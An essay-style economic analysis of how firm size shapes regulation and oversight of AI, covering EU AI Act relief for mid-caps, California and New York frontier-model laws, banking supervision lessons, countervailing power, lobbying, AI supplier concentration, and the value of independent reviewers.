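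Some penalties are also too dangerous to use. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might hurt the wider economy. For such a firm, the fine in the formula is limited to what the government is willing to impose.

Very large firms may also help write the rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. In his classic 1971 account, George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One reason large firms may have more influence is that each gains more from a favorable rule. Suppose a weaker rule would save an industry $100 million a year and a campaign for it costs $5 million. A company with half the market would save $50 million and could pay for the whole campaign. If a thousand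 equal firms shared the market, each would save $100,000, and at least fifty of them would have to agree to pay. By this logic, an industry with fewer and larger firms should find it easier to capture its regulator, unless rivals or customers push back.

### Why small firms get exemptions, and what the exemptions do

Many laws exempt firms below a certain size, and there is a sound economic case for this. Much of the cost of following a rule is the same for every firm. If compliance costs $200,000 a year and prevents harm equal to 1% of sales, the rule is worth applying to a firm with $40 million in sales, where it prevents $400,000 of harm. For a firm with $5 million in sales, it prevents only $50,000, so society would lose by enforcing it. On these numbers, the law should exempt firms with sales below $20 million.

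Some firms stay small to avoid rules that apply above a certain size. Many French labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. French records show a pile-up of firms just below 50 and a sharp drop at 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate what the laws cost. They started from Lucas's theory that better managers run larger firms, and inferred a higher cost the more firms stayed small when their managers could run bigger ones. They put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

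The tax is a small share of payroll, but it applies all at once when a firm hires its 50th employee. If every worker costs €40,000 a year and the tax covers the whole payroll, the 50th employee adds a tax bill of €46,000 and so costs €86,000, more than twice as much as the 49th. An earlier version of the paper found that workers lost the most from these laws, because some firms that would have hired them didn't, and that small firms gained the most.

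Hsieh and Olken found no such pile-up at three thresholds in poorer countries: the 100 employees at which India's labour rules tighten, the sales level at which Indonesian firms must pay value-added tax, and the level at which Mexican firms pay a higher tax rate. They suggest that authorities there enforce the rules imperfectly, or that the burden is too light to hold many firms back.

The two results are consistent, because a size threshold discourages firms from growing past it only if the rule above it is costly and enforced. A cluster of firms just below the threshold is therefore a sign of effective enforcement as well as of a badly placed threshold. If there is no cluster, it may be only because nobody checks.

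In the French case, a firm that stops at 49 employees never reaches 100, so a threshold below the mid-sized band can shrink the band even without AI. AI would make it easier to stay below the threshold. The 50th employee costs €86,000 in the example, but an AI agent doing the same work doesn't count as an employee, so the firm can increase its sales without making that hire.

### Europe's relief for smaller firms

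The EU's AI Act sets duties mostly by what an AI system does, with the strictest applying to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act gave small firms some relief from the start, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, extended that relief (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

The amendment adds a size class, the "small mid-cap", for firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) gives the limits as 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. ACT is a trade association whose members had complained about the burden of the high-risk rules. Most firms in the 100-to-499 band now qualify for relief as either SMEs or small mid-caps. The lawmakers' stated aim was to keep firms from facing the rules for large companies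 as soon as they outgrow SME status, which is the French problem.

Mid-caps and SMEs can use a simplified form for the technical documents that high-risk systems need, and the bodies that certify those systems must accept it. Both can also scale their quality-management procedures to their size. SMEs with no partner or linked companies can simplify some of those procedures further, but mid-caps cannot. A 200-person firm that sells hiring software therefore has less to write than a very large company would, but the underlying requirements are the same.

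Fines changed more. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most duties, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. Large firms face the higher of the two figures and SMEs the lower. The Omnibus extends the lower figure to mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. The table applies these limits to four invented firms.

| Firm | Turnover | Maximum fine, high-risk duties | Maximum fine, prohibited practices |
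|---|---|---|---|
| SME | €20 million | €0.6 million | €1.4 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €35 million |
| Too large for a mid-cap | €200 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| Giant | €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €3.5 billion |

Before the Omnibus, the mid-cap could be fined up to €15 million for breaching high-risk duties. With a 5% chance of inspection, the Omnibus has cut its expected loss from €750,000 to €150,000. The lower maximum may be fair to the firm, but it weakens deterrence where inspections had the best chance of working. For prohibited practices, the mid-cap could be fined up to 35% of its turnover, against 7% for both the SME and the giant. These figures are based on maximum fines, and authorities have to keep fines proportionate and consider whether a smaller firm could survive them.

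Regulators were also not ready. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawmakers' reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervisory authorities.

The same law splits supervision roughly by size. The European Commission's AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions such as some systems used by banks and police. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, order the company to provide access to its AI and explain it, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. National authorities supervise nearly everyone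 else. If one of them suspects a violation by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

A mid-sized firm that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model answers to its national authority, but the supplier holds much of the information the authority needs. The law requires the two companies to agree in writing on what the supplier will share. A firm that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one can also demand documents and technical access from the original maker, unless the maker had clearly ruled out such a change. A careful maker will rule it out, and the regulator may then be dealing with a 200-person firm that can't explain its own product.

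### California and New York

California and New York have laws regulating the companies that train the most powerful models. Under both laws, a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, and neither definition depends on the number of employees.

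California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is very similar but adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

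These thresholds exclude almost every business. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use models, host them or build applications on them. As a result, neither law burdens mid-sized firms or does much to protect them from other firms' use of AI.

The penalties look weak when put into the formula. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day, and one with $20 billion takes under half an hour. Even if regulators caught every violation, a company could gain far more than the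 fine by releasing a model a month early. The main penalty clauses also cover only large frontier developers, so they set no fine for a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold and fails to publish the required reports.

New York's law was tougher at first. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the earlier maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million, and large developers were defined by computing power rather than revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. This is what Stigler's theory predicts, but it isn't proof of capture. The amendments also brought New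 York into line with California, which spares companies from following two sets of rules, and the law still imposed new duties on the industry.

New York solved the common problem of paying for supervision. The state charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the law, so its new office doesn't depend on the legislature for money every year. The fee is compulsory, but the companies that pay it, perhaps a dozen, have an interest in keeping the office small.

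Federal policy could still weaken both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Which thresholds still work

Regulators use size thresholds as a proxy for things that are harder to measure, such as how much harm a firm could do or whether it can afford to comply with a rule. Headcount was a decent proxy for both when producing more required more workers. The table applies three kinds of threshold to hypothetical firms.

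| Firm | Over 250 staff | Over $20 million in sales | Over 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 staff, 300 AI agents, $30 million in sales | no | yes | no |
| Manufacturer with 300 staff, $60 million in sales | yes | yes | no |
| AI laboratory with 40 staff, no sales yet | no | no | yes |

A headcount test covers only the manufacturer, probably the least worrying of the three. Europe's size classes also use turnover and total assets, but this leaves a gap, because an SME may exceed the turnover limit if its total assets stay below €43 million. An eight-person company with €200 million in turnover could still count as an SME if it rented its computers and owned almost nothing. Such a company also couldn't pay for a serious accident.

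Revenue reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance and, roughly, the number of customers at risk. A revenue threshold misses companies funded mainly by investors, and it can be slow to catch fast-growing ones. California and New York count affiliates' revenue, which stops a company from splitting itself in two to stay under the threshold.

Computing power is a good measure of which companies might build the most dangerous models, but a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about a ninth of that in two years and fall below a threshold set at 10^26. California's legislators wrote in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's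 Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027.

Legislators could also adapt the headcount measure by adding a firm's AI spending to its payroll, two figures that Imas and colleagues want statistical agencies to collect. A company with eight employees earning $100,000 each and $5.2 million in AI bills would then count as having 60 employees. Falling AI prices would lower this count even if the agents did the same work, so legislators would have to adjust the threshold often.

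Rules based on what an AI system does don't depend on any of these measures. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants does the same harm to each of them whether its maker has eight employees or 8,000. So the EU's approach is the most durable for ordinary harms. But it again makes the firms hard to find, because a company register doesn't show who uses AI for what. The EU keeps a database for this, where makers must list a system used in a sensitive area even if they have judged it not to be high-risk. The Omnibus shortened the entry but kept the duty to register.

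### The case for a few large firms

Perhaps a regulator should welcome concentration. If an industry consisted of ten giant firms, a regulator with 500 inspectors could keep 50 in each all year. If it consisted of 100,000 firms and each inspector could visit 20 a year, each firm would be inspected once a decade. Giant firms also have well-known brands, ample funds and full-time staff to deal with regulators, and the gains from cheating are easier to spot when there are only ten sets of accounts.

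Tiny firms may not need much supervision of their own, because most of them rent their AI. If 10,000 small firms use the same model, the developer can fix a dangerous fault for all of them at once, so a regulator has to persuade only one company. This works well for dangers in the model itself, such as help with building weapons, but badly for harm that depends on how a firm uses the model. A developer can't easily tell that a lender is feeding its model biased data, for example. Also, once a model's weights are public, the developer can't change the copies that others already run.

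AI could also help the regulator. Software that reads every firm's filings, advertisements and customer complaints might raise the micro-firm's chance of getting caught from 0.001 to 0.1, which would raise its expected loss from $50 to $5,000. That would do more than any increase in fines. But even certain detection can't take more than $50,000 from a firm that owns $50,000, so the regulator would still need compulsory insurance or a licence it can withdraw. Giants would have AI too, and would know their own systems better than the regulator does. The regulator's AI might also come from one of the companies it supervises.

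### What banking shows

Banks are a good test of how firm size affects oversight because governments have supervised them closely for generations, in countries with a few large banks and in countries with thousands of small ones. Canada's record supports the case for concentration. Six banks hold about nine-tenths of the country's banking assets, and one federal agency supervises their soundness. None of them failed or needed government capital in the 2008 financial crisis, although they received public help with short-term funding. Canada also had stricter mortgage lending, so supervision doesn't fully explain the result.

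Britain had a similarly concentrated system and a single regulator, but the government still had to buy most of the Royal Bank of Scotland's shares to save it. The bank's balance sheet had grown larger than Britain's yearly output. In a 2011 report on the collapse, the regulator admitted that it had assigned too few people to the bank. Having only a few firms to watch made close supervision practical, but did not ensure that the regulator would do it.

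Of the thousands of banks in the United States, 465 failed between 2008 and 2012. Most were small, and the authorities sold or closed them one at a time while insured depositors kept their money. When the giant investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, panic spread around the world in days. Supervisors make more mistakes when they oversee many small firms, but each mistake is usually survivable, while a mistake about a giant firm can bring down the others that deal with it.

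Close attention doesn't guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen the bank's weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed.

Size thresholds can delay tougher oversight of fast-growing firms. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for automatically applying the strictest bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank then grew from about $71 billion to over $200 billion in two years, and tougher rules took effect so slowly that its first official stress test wasn't due until 2024. The AI laws in California and New York have a similar lag because they measure size by the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer that took in $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January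 2028.

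## Mid-sized firms as a check on larger ones

Regulators can restrain a large company, but so can its suppliers by refusing its terms, its customers by leaving, and its rivals by taking it to court. A firm with 300 employees can be any of the three, so with fewer mid-sized firms, the public might lose some restraints that no government has to pay for. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how much such restraints are worth.

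### Power on the other side of the market

John Kenneth Galbraith made the classic case that customers and suppliers can restrain large companies in *American Capitalism* (1952; central chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, 2001). Economists of his time expected rivals to restrain a company, because a textile mill that overcharged would lose its buyers to another mill. Galbraith thought this no longer worked well in industries with three or four giant sellers, which tended to avoid undercutting each other's prices. He argued that strong buyers and suppliers now did more of the restraining, and called their strength countervailing power.

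Galbraith thought that market power gives rise to this opposing power. Customers who are overcharged have a reason to organise, and if they do, they can win a share of the seller's extra profit. Steel companies still worked their men 72 hours a week in the early 1920s, and he thought this abuse did more than any organiser's skill to produce the steelworkers' union. He noticed that unions were strongest where employers were strongest, as in cars, steel and rubber. Farm workers, whose employers were mostly small, had hardly any unions except in California, where large farmers had power over their workers.

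Big retailers were his other main example. A grocery chain could make a product itself, give all its orders to one supplier in return for a lower price, or just leave a supplier unsure about next year's order.

Galbraith also listed cases where the restraint failed. Car makers and oil companies escaped it by running their own distribution or by selling through small, dependent dealers. House builders competed hard, but each bought a few materials at a time from powerful suppliers, so houses stayed expensive. The restraint also disappeared whenever demand exceeded supply, because sellers with other buyers waiting could ignore any one customer.

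Galbraith's strong buyers were giants such as Sears. A firm of 300 people is closer to the house builder, one of his weak buyers, unless it joins with others, as independent shops did through cooperative buying groups. On his theory, merging ten mid-sized buyers into one large one could even strengthen the restraint on their supplier, so his argument is a poor reason by itself for wanting many mid-sized firms.

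### Who keeps the gains

George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith hadn't explained why a strong buyer would get rid of a strong seller's monopoly gains instead of taking a share of them.

Suppose a factory makes a kettle for 40, and a hundred competing shops buy it for 90 and sell it for 100. The shops merge into one chain, which forces the factory's price down to 65. If the chain has no rivals, it can keep charging 100, so 25 per kettle moves from the factory to the chain and shoppers gain nothing. If a second chain gets the same discount and competes for the same shoppers, the retail price should fall towards 75.

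In *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for strong competition law, Alexander (2020) points out that two powerful companies can reach the first outcome without any agreement, so it is legal. She cites a study in which mergers between middlemen lowered consumer prices only when suppliers faced little competition, the middlemen faced a lot, and the merging firms weren't close rivals. Studies of American health care found that consolidated insurers paid hospitals less, but patients' premiums still rose. Gaudin (2017) finds a similar result in a general model of bargaining, where retailers with more buying power often pay suppliers less but generally don't lower their own prices.

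Strong buyers may not gain much for themselves either if they have only one supplier. Snyder's (2008) encyclopedia entry, *Countervailing Power*, describes two studies, one of medicines and one of hospital services, in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. This weakens Galbraith's claim that countervailing power had largely replaced competition, since a buyer needs a second seller before it can threaten to leave the first.

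Stigler therefore had the stronger argument about prices. His objection is even stronger when applied to oversight, because a customer that has won a share of its supplier's gains has little reason to expose the supplier.

### What a firm of 300 people can do

Tiny firms have the same legal rights as mid-sized ones but seldom the money or staff to use them. For example, a hypothetical firm with 300 employees and $60 million in sales would have more of both than one with five employees and $500,000 in sales.

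- A lawsuit that costs $1 million a year takes 1.7% of the larger firm's sales. It costs the smaller firm twice what it sells.
- Anyone can complain to a competition authority, but investigators will want contracts, price records and somebody to explain them. The larger firm has a finance department.
- If the larger firm spends $600,000 a year on cloud computing, it may get a negotiated contract. The smaller one clicks "accept".
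- Switching to another supplier takes engineers, to move the data and rebuild the connections.
- Two hundred firms that each pay $10,000 a year can run a trade association on $2 million. At $100 each, it would need 20,000 members.

In 1997 the American tape maker LePage's sued 3M, a company many times its size. 3M, which makes Scotch tape, held over 90% of the US market for transparent tape in the 1990s, while LePage's mostly made cheaper tape that shops sold under their own names. 3M offered big retailers rebates that depended on how much they bought across many of its product lines. LePage's had no such range, and it lost customers including Kmart and Staples. A jury put its losses at $22.8 million, which American antitrust law tripled to about $68.5 million. Appeal judges overturned the verdict in 2002, and the full court restored it in 2003. Losses of that size suggest LePage's was well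 inside the middle market by revenue.

Kmart and Staples were the kind of strong buyers Galbraith had in mind, but they took the rebates, and a mid-sized rival, LePage's, restrained 3M. It is less certain whether the public gained, because LePage's never showed that 3M sold its tape below cost, and shoppers may have benefited from the rebates. Another appeal court rejected the reasoning of the ruling against 3M in 2008.

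### Why some firms lobby and others don't

Mid-sized firms can also influence the rules, but usually only as a group, and Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to act. Suppose 400 mid-sized firms sell through one online marketplace, and a law capping its fees would save each of them $50,000 a year. A campaign for the law would cost $2 million, or $5,000 per firm. But every firm would get the saving whether it paid or not, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The marketplace doesn't have this problem, because it can oppose the law on its own. Organizing would be even harder for 40,000 tiny firms that would save $500 each. Their total saving would be the same, but each firm's share of the campaign would be only $50, which is hardly worth the trouble of collecting.

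Olson's remedy was to give members something that non-members can't have, such as cheap insurance or training. Many trade associations do this, and it works better when members can afford a substantial subscription.

Bombardini (2008), in *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation*, adds that political activity has a fixed cost, because a firm first has to find out which politicians matter and how to reach them. If that costs $100,000 and a favourable rule is worth 0.2% of sales, political activity pays off only for firms with more than $50 million in sales. Our 300-person firm is just above that threshold, but a firm with 130 people and $26 million in sales is well below it.

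One study matched the campaign contributions of American companies to their size. Of 3,089 companies with data for 1988, 478 gave money through a political action committee (PAC), the legal channel for company contributions, and they gave about $62,000 on average. In 225 of 226 manufacturing industries, the smallest contributor was larger than the average firm. Industries with a wider spread of firm sizes also had more protection from imports. Protection might have changed the size of American firms, so the study used the sizes of European firms in the same industries to isolate the effect of firm size on protection. The effect was modest. When the politically active firms' share of output rose by one standard deviation, the share of products with import barriers rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 10%.

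Her data are old and exclude private companies, which make up most mid-sized firms. But the logic holds whether mid-sized firms shrink or are bought. Those that shrink below the threshold stop taking part in politics individually. If larger companies buy them, their sales are still represented, but by fewer firms.

### What happens after a merger

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, explain why having fewer firms should mean more lobbying even if firms could solve Olson's problem. In their model, the price that buyers will pay is

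*P* = *A* + *R* − *Q*,

where *A* measures the size of the market, *Q* is the total amount that the firms sell, and *R* is the help they get from regulation, such as a tax on a competing import. Each unit costs 1 to make. By the standard formula for this kind of market, each of *n* equal firms earns a profit of

((*A* + *R* − 1)/(*n* + 1))².

With *A* at 11, a rule that raises *R* from 0 to 1 has the following value.

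| Firms in the industry | Gain to each firm | Gain to all firms together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.74 |

Ten firms compete away most of the benefit of a rule, so even a perfectly united group of ten would pay only a third as much for it as a monopolist would.

They tested the prediction on American companies that filed accounts with the stock-market regulator from 1999 to 2017. They counted merging companies as one unit both before and after the merger, so that combining two lobbying budgets would not by itself register as a rise. One method followed each unit's lobbying spending over time. The other compared companies that economy-wide waves of mergers affected to different degrees.

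By both methods, lobbying spending rose after a merger by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15% to 35%. The increase was larger for bigger companies and for companies in the same industry, and trade associations spent more too. Evidence on campaign contributions was weaker. Mergers also brought new companies into politics. Only 8% of companies lobbied at the start, and a merger raised the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Companies that had set one up then lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

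Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that lobbying spending rose before the mergers, as it might have if companies had been seeking approval for them. Executives and analysts also did not talk more about political risk afterwards. The results still depend on the assumption that nothing else both prompted the mergers and made lobbying more worthwhile.

Other research casts doubt on the wider claim. The legal scholar Sepehr Shahshahani and the political scientist Nolan McCarty found that concentrated industries don't have more concentrated lobbying, and don't spend a larger share of revenue on it (summarised in Fordham Law News, 2023). They compared whole industries, whereas Cowgill and colleagues followed the same companies through a sudden change, which is better evidence of cause. Equal shares of revenue can also buy unequal influence. One company that spends $1 million on lobbying can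 hire a team, while a hundred companies with $10,000 each would have to pool their money to do so, which Olson's problem makes difficult.

### Money, power and more money

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) worries about a "Medici vicious circle", in which a company uses money to get political power and uses that power to make more money. He argues that market power makes a company better at politics, partly because officials are more likely to believe its hints that it will hire them later if they expect it to be around in ten years. Market power also gives the company more to lose, and so more reason to be in politics. His oldest example is England's East India Company, which got a 15-year monopoly in 1600 and used loans, lobbying and bribes to keep part of it until 1833.

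Zingales thinks the growth of large companies has reduced the number of conflicting interests within each industry. When an industry has many firms, one of them often opposes what another wants, and politicians hear from both. This seems the best political argument for having many mid-sized firms, because it holds even if they aren't public-spirited, as long as they disagree with the largest ones.

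His modern evidence is suggestive at best. He notes that the US Federal Trade Commission dropped a case against Google although its staff had found unlawful conduct, and that people from Google and associated organisations visited the White House 427 times between Barack Obama's first inauguration and October 2015. But the Commission's economists doubted the case, which could also explain the decision.

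He also points out that the main employer in a town has political influence even if it faces stiff competition elsewhere. In a small town, that employer may well have only 300 employees. Mid-sized firms probably matter most on their own in local politics, while in a capital city they need an association. Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026), a post on the website of a member of the European Parliament, reports that about 173 companies and business associations each spend over €1 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. Together they spend about €382 million, 50% more than in 2020. A company with €60 million in sales would have to spend 3.7% of that to match their average of €2.2 million. The technology industry spends the most, at €73 million, according to LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Business Spends More on Lobbying Than Ever* (2026).

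### When mid-sized firms oppose the rules

Mid-sized firms don't always use their influence in ways that help oversight. They often ask for exemptions. In Europe, for example, smaller firms complained about the AI Act before lawmakers gave them relief. With fewer mid-sized firms, some rules might be stricter.

Large companies sometimes want strict rules. Macedoni and Weinberger explain in *Lobbying for Regulations* that a rule can raise a large company's costs and still help it, if the rule hurts smaller rivals more. This can happen when compliance costs about the same for every firm, because some of the smaller firms close and the larger one picks up their customers. In a summary for ProMarket, they report that larger firms lobby more in favour of regulation, whether size means revenue, employment or market share. The link is strongest in concentrated industries such as tobacco, and where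 compliance costs are mostly fixed, as in pharmaceuticals.

So the objection is partly right, but only for a particular kind of rule. Without mid-sized firms, one would expect more support for licences, certificates and paperwork that large firms can easily afford, and less for caps on marketplace fees or a right to move data to another cloud provider. Some expensive rules are good, and developers of dangerous AI models should perhaps have to pay for thorough testing. But lawmakers would hear less from people who could tell them which costs are necessary and which only keep rivals out.

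### How concentrated the AI suppliers are

A mid-sized firm that uses AI depends on several layers of suppliers. In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) lists chips, cloud computing, model training, and the interfaces customers use to reach the models, and argues that a few corporations control every layer. He expects this to last because AI has improved largely through more computing and more data, which makes entry more expensive and gives the leaders an advantage they can build on.

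Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. Analysts in 2025 commonly put its share at 80% or more. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to a Xinhua report of November 2026. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of cloud computing at 30%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13% in mid-2025. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.15 for cloud computing and 0.28 for models. The index for chips is at least 0.64. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18.

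Customers still switch model suppliers even though the market is highly concentrated. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% in two years, so a leading supplier that disappoints its customers can lose them quickly. But large cloud companies also own stakes in model suppliers. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A firm that switches models may still end up paying the same cloud company.

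### What a customer can threaten

A customer's bargaining power depends on its next-best option. The most a firm will pay for the best model is the price of the alternative, plus the value it would lose by using a worse one, plus the cost of switching.

Suppose the best closed model, which customers can reach only through its developer or a partner, would save a firm of 300 people $1 million a year. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would save it $900,000 but cost $200,000 to run and $150,000 to switch to, leaving a net saving of $550,000 in the first year. The firm would then pay up to $450,000 for the closed model that year. If the open model saved only $600,000, the limit would rise to $750,000. With no alternative, it would be $1 million.

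Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best public closed models by only about three months. For invoices, translations and customer emails, a model three months behind the best will usually do. Open models also protect firms that never use them, because suppliers know that their customers could switch. Even tiny firms can rent an open model from a hosting company, though mid-sized firms are more likely to have staff who can manage the move.

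However, the three-month figure overstates the threat. It is an average across tasks, and Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. Some customers can't or won't use a Chinese model, and Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Moonshot could also decide not to release its next model's weights.

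Even a good alternative supplier helps a firm more with prices than with oversight. A firm may want to see a model's safety tests, or to be warned before the supplier changes the model. If it spends $600,000 a year with a supplier that sells $50 billion, it accounts for about 0.001% of the supplier's sales, and the supplier can do without it. A thousand such firms acting together would account for 1.2%, enough to get a meeting. American law generally allows firms to buy as a group, but an agreement to boycott a supplier is much riskier. Alexander notes that courts have been sceptical when companies claim that they colluded only to counter a stronger one, as they were when Apple argued that Amazon's strength in e-books justified its arrangement with publishers.

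Customers have even less power over chip makers. Nvidia's doubled revenue suggests that demand is strong, and Galbraith thought countervailing power stopped working when demand was strong. The buyers with real leverage are Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips, much as the retailers Galbraith described made their own goods. A mid-sized firm gains from this only if competition between cloud companies makes them pass the savings on to customers.

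### Voters and lawsuits

People who buy nothing from AI companies can also restrain them. On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that they sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B.

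No mid-sized customer could affect an AI company's plans as much in one day as these votes can. But the votes cover only the buildings, not what happens inside them, and a company can also build in the next county or in another country. If enough places refuse, computing will become scarcer, and by Galbraith's reasoning the suppliers that already have it will gain power over their customers.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

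If the case gets far enough, the nonprofits could obtain internal documents that customers never see, but they must first show that they are entitled to sue. Under California's main unfair-competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, though the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that this can include staff time an organisation had to divert to fighting the practice. A firm that lost sales would have a simpler claim. A judge may also decide that halting a whole line of research is a matter for legislators.

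The nonprofits do have one advantage over firms, which is that they are willing to ask for a halt. A company with 300 employees that runs its customer service on Claude has good reason not to want Anthropic to stop. Unions, Galbraith's clearest example of countervailing power, might also be willing, but AI agents don't join unions, and a company that grows without hiring has fewer workers who could join one.

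Firms that do business with a large company learn things about it that voters and nonprofits can't easily find out. A business customer notices when a supplier changes a default setting, drops a feature or starts charging for something that used to be free, and it has the invoices to prove it. Nonprofits could use these records in court, but the firms would have to hand them over, and many would hesitate to give evidence against a supplier they can't quickly replace.

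## How many independent parties can check AI

Pluralism of oversight means that several parties can check AI without depending on one another or on the company they are checking. At least nine kinds of people and organisations can find out what a company does with AI, including business customers that keep their invoices. If mid-sized firms dwindle, the effect on oversight will depend on how many of the other parties remain and whether they notice different things.

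| Who checks | Who pays | How they get access | Would a thinner middle matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own teams | the developer | automatically | no |
| Government institutes | taxpayers | by agreement, or by law | no |
| Outside evaluators | mostly donors and governments | the developer lets them in | hardly |
| Auditors | the company they audit | by law for accounts, by contract for AI | yes, for smaller auditors |
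| Insurers | policyholders | as a condition of cover | yes, it would cost them customers |
| Business customers | themselves | by contract | yes, most directly |
| Journalists | readers, advertisers, donors | published documents and sources | somewhat, since many newspapers are mid-sized firms |
| Courts | taxpayers and the parties | by ordering disclosure | somewhat, since fewer firms could afford to sue |
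| Employees | their employer | they work there | yes, if fewer people do the work |

Insurers may stop checking AI for reasons of their own. Since January 2026, standard forms from the insurance-data company Verisk have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it.

Journalists can do useful work without inside access. Most coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led with the company's rating of the danger from its models' misbehaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* focused instead on Anthropic's disclosure, in Section 4, that filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

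### When three reviewers are worth little more than one

Suppose three reviewers examine the same AI system, and each misses a particular fault 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that half the time they share one blind spot, so that they either all see the fault or all miss it. The chance that all three miss it becomes

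0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 16%,

six times as high. Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps.

| Number of reviewers | All miss it, independent | All miss it, shared blind spot half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 15.0% |

Adding a fourth reviewer who resembles the first three lowers the chance that everyone misses the fault only from 16.4% to 15.4%. Adding one who is much worse at the job, and misses the fault 70% of the time but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 11.4%. So one mediocre reviewer from outside the group can reduce the risk more than any number of additional experts who think alike.

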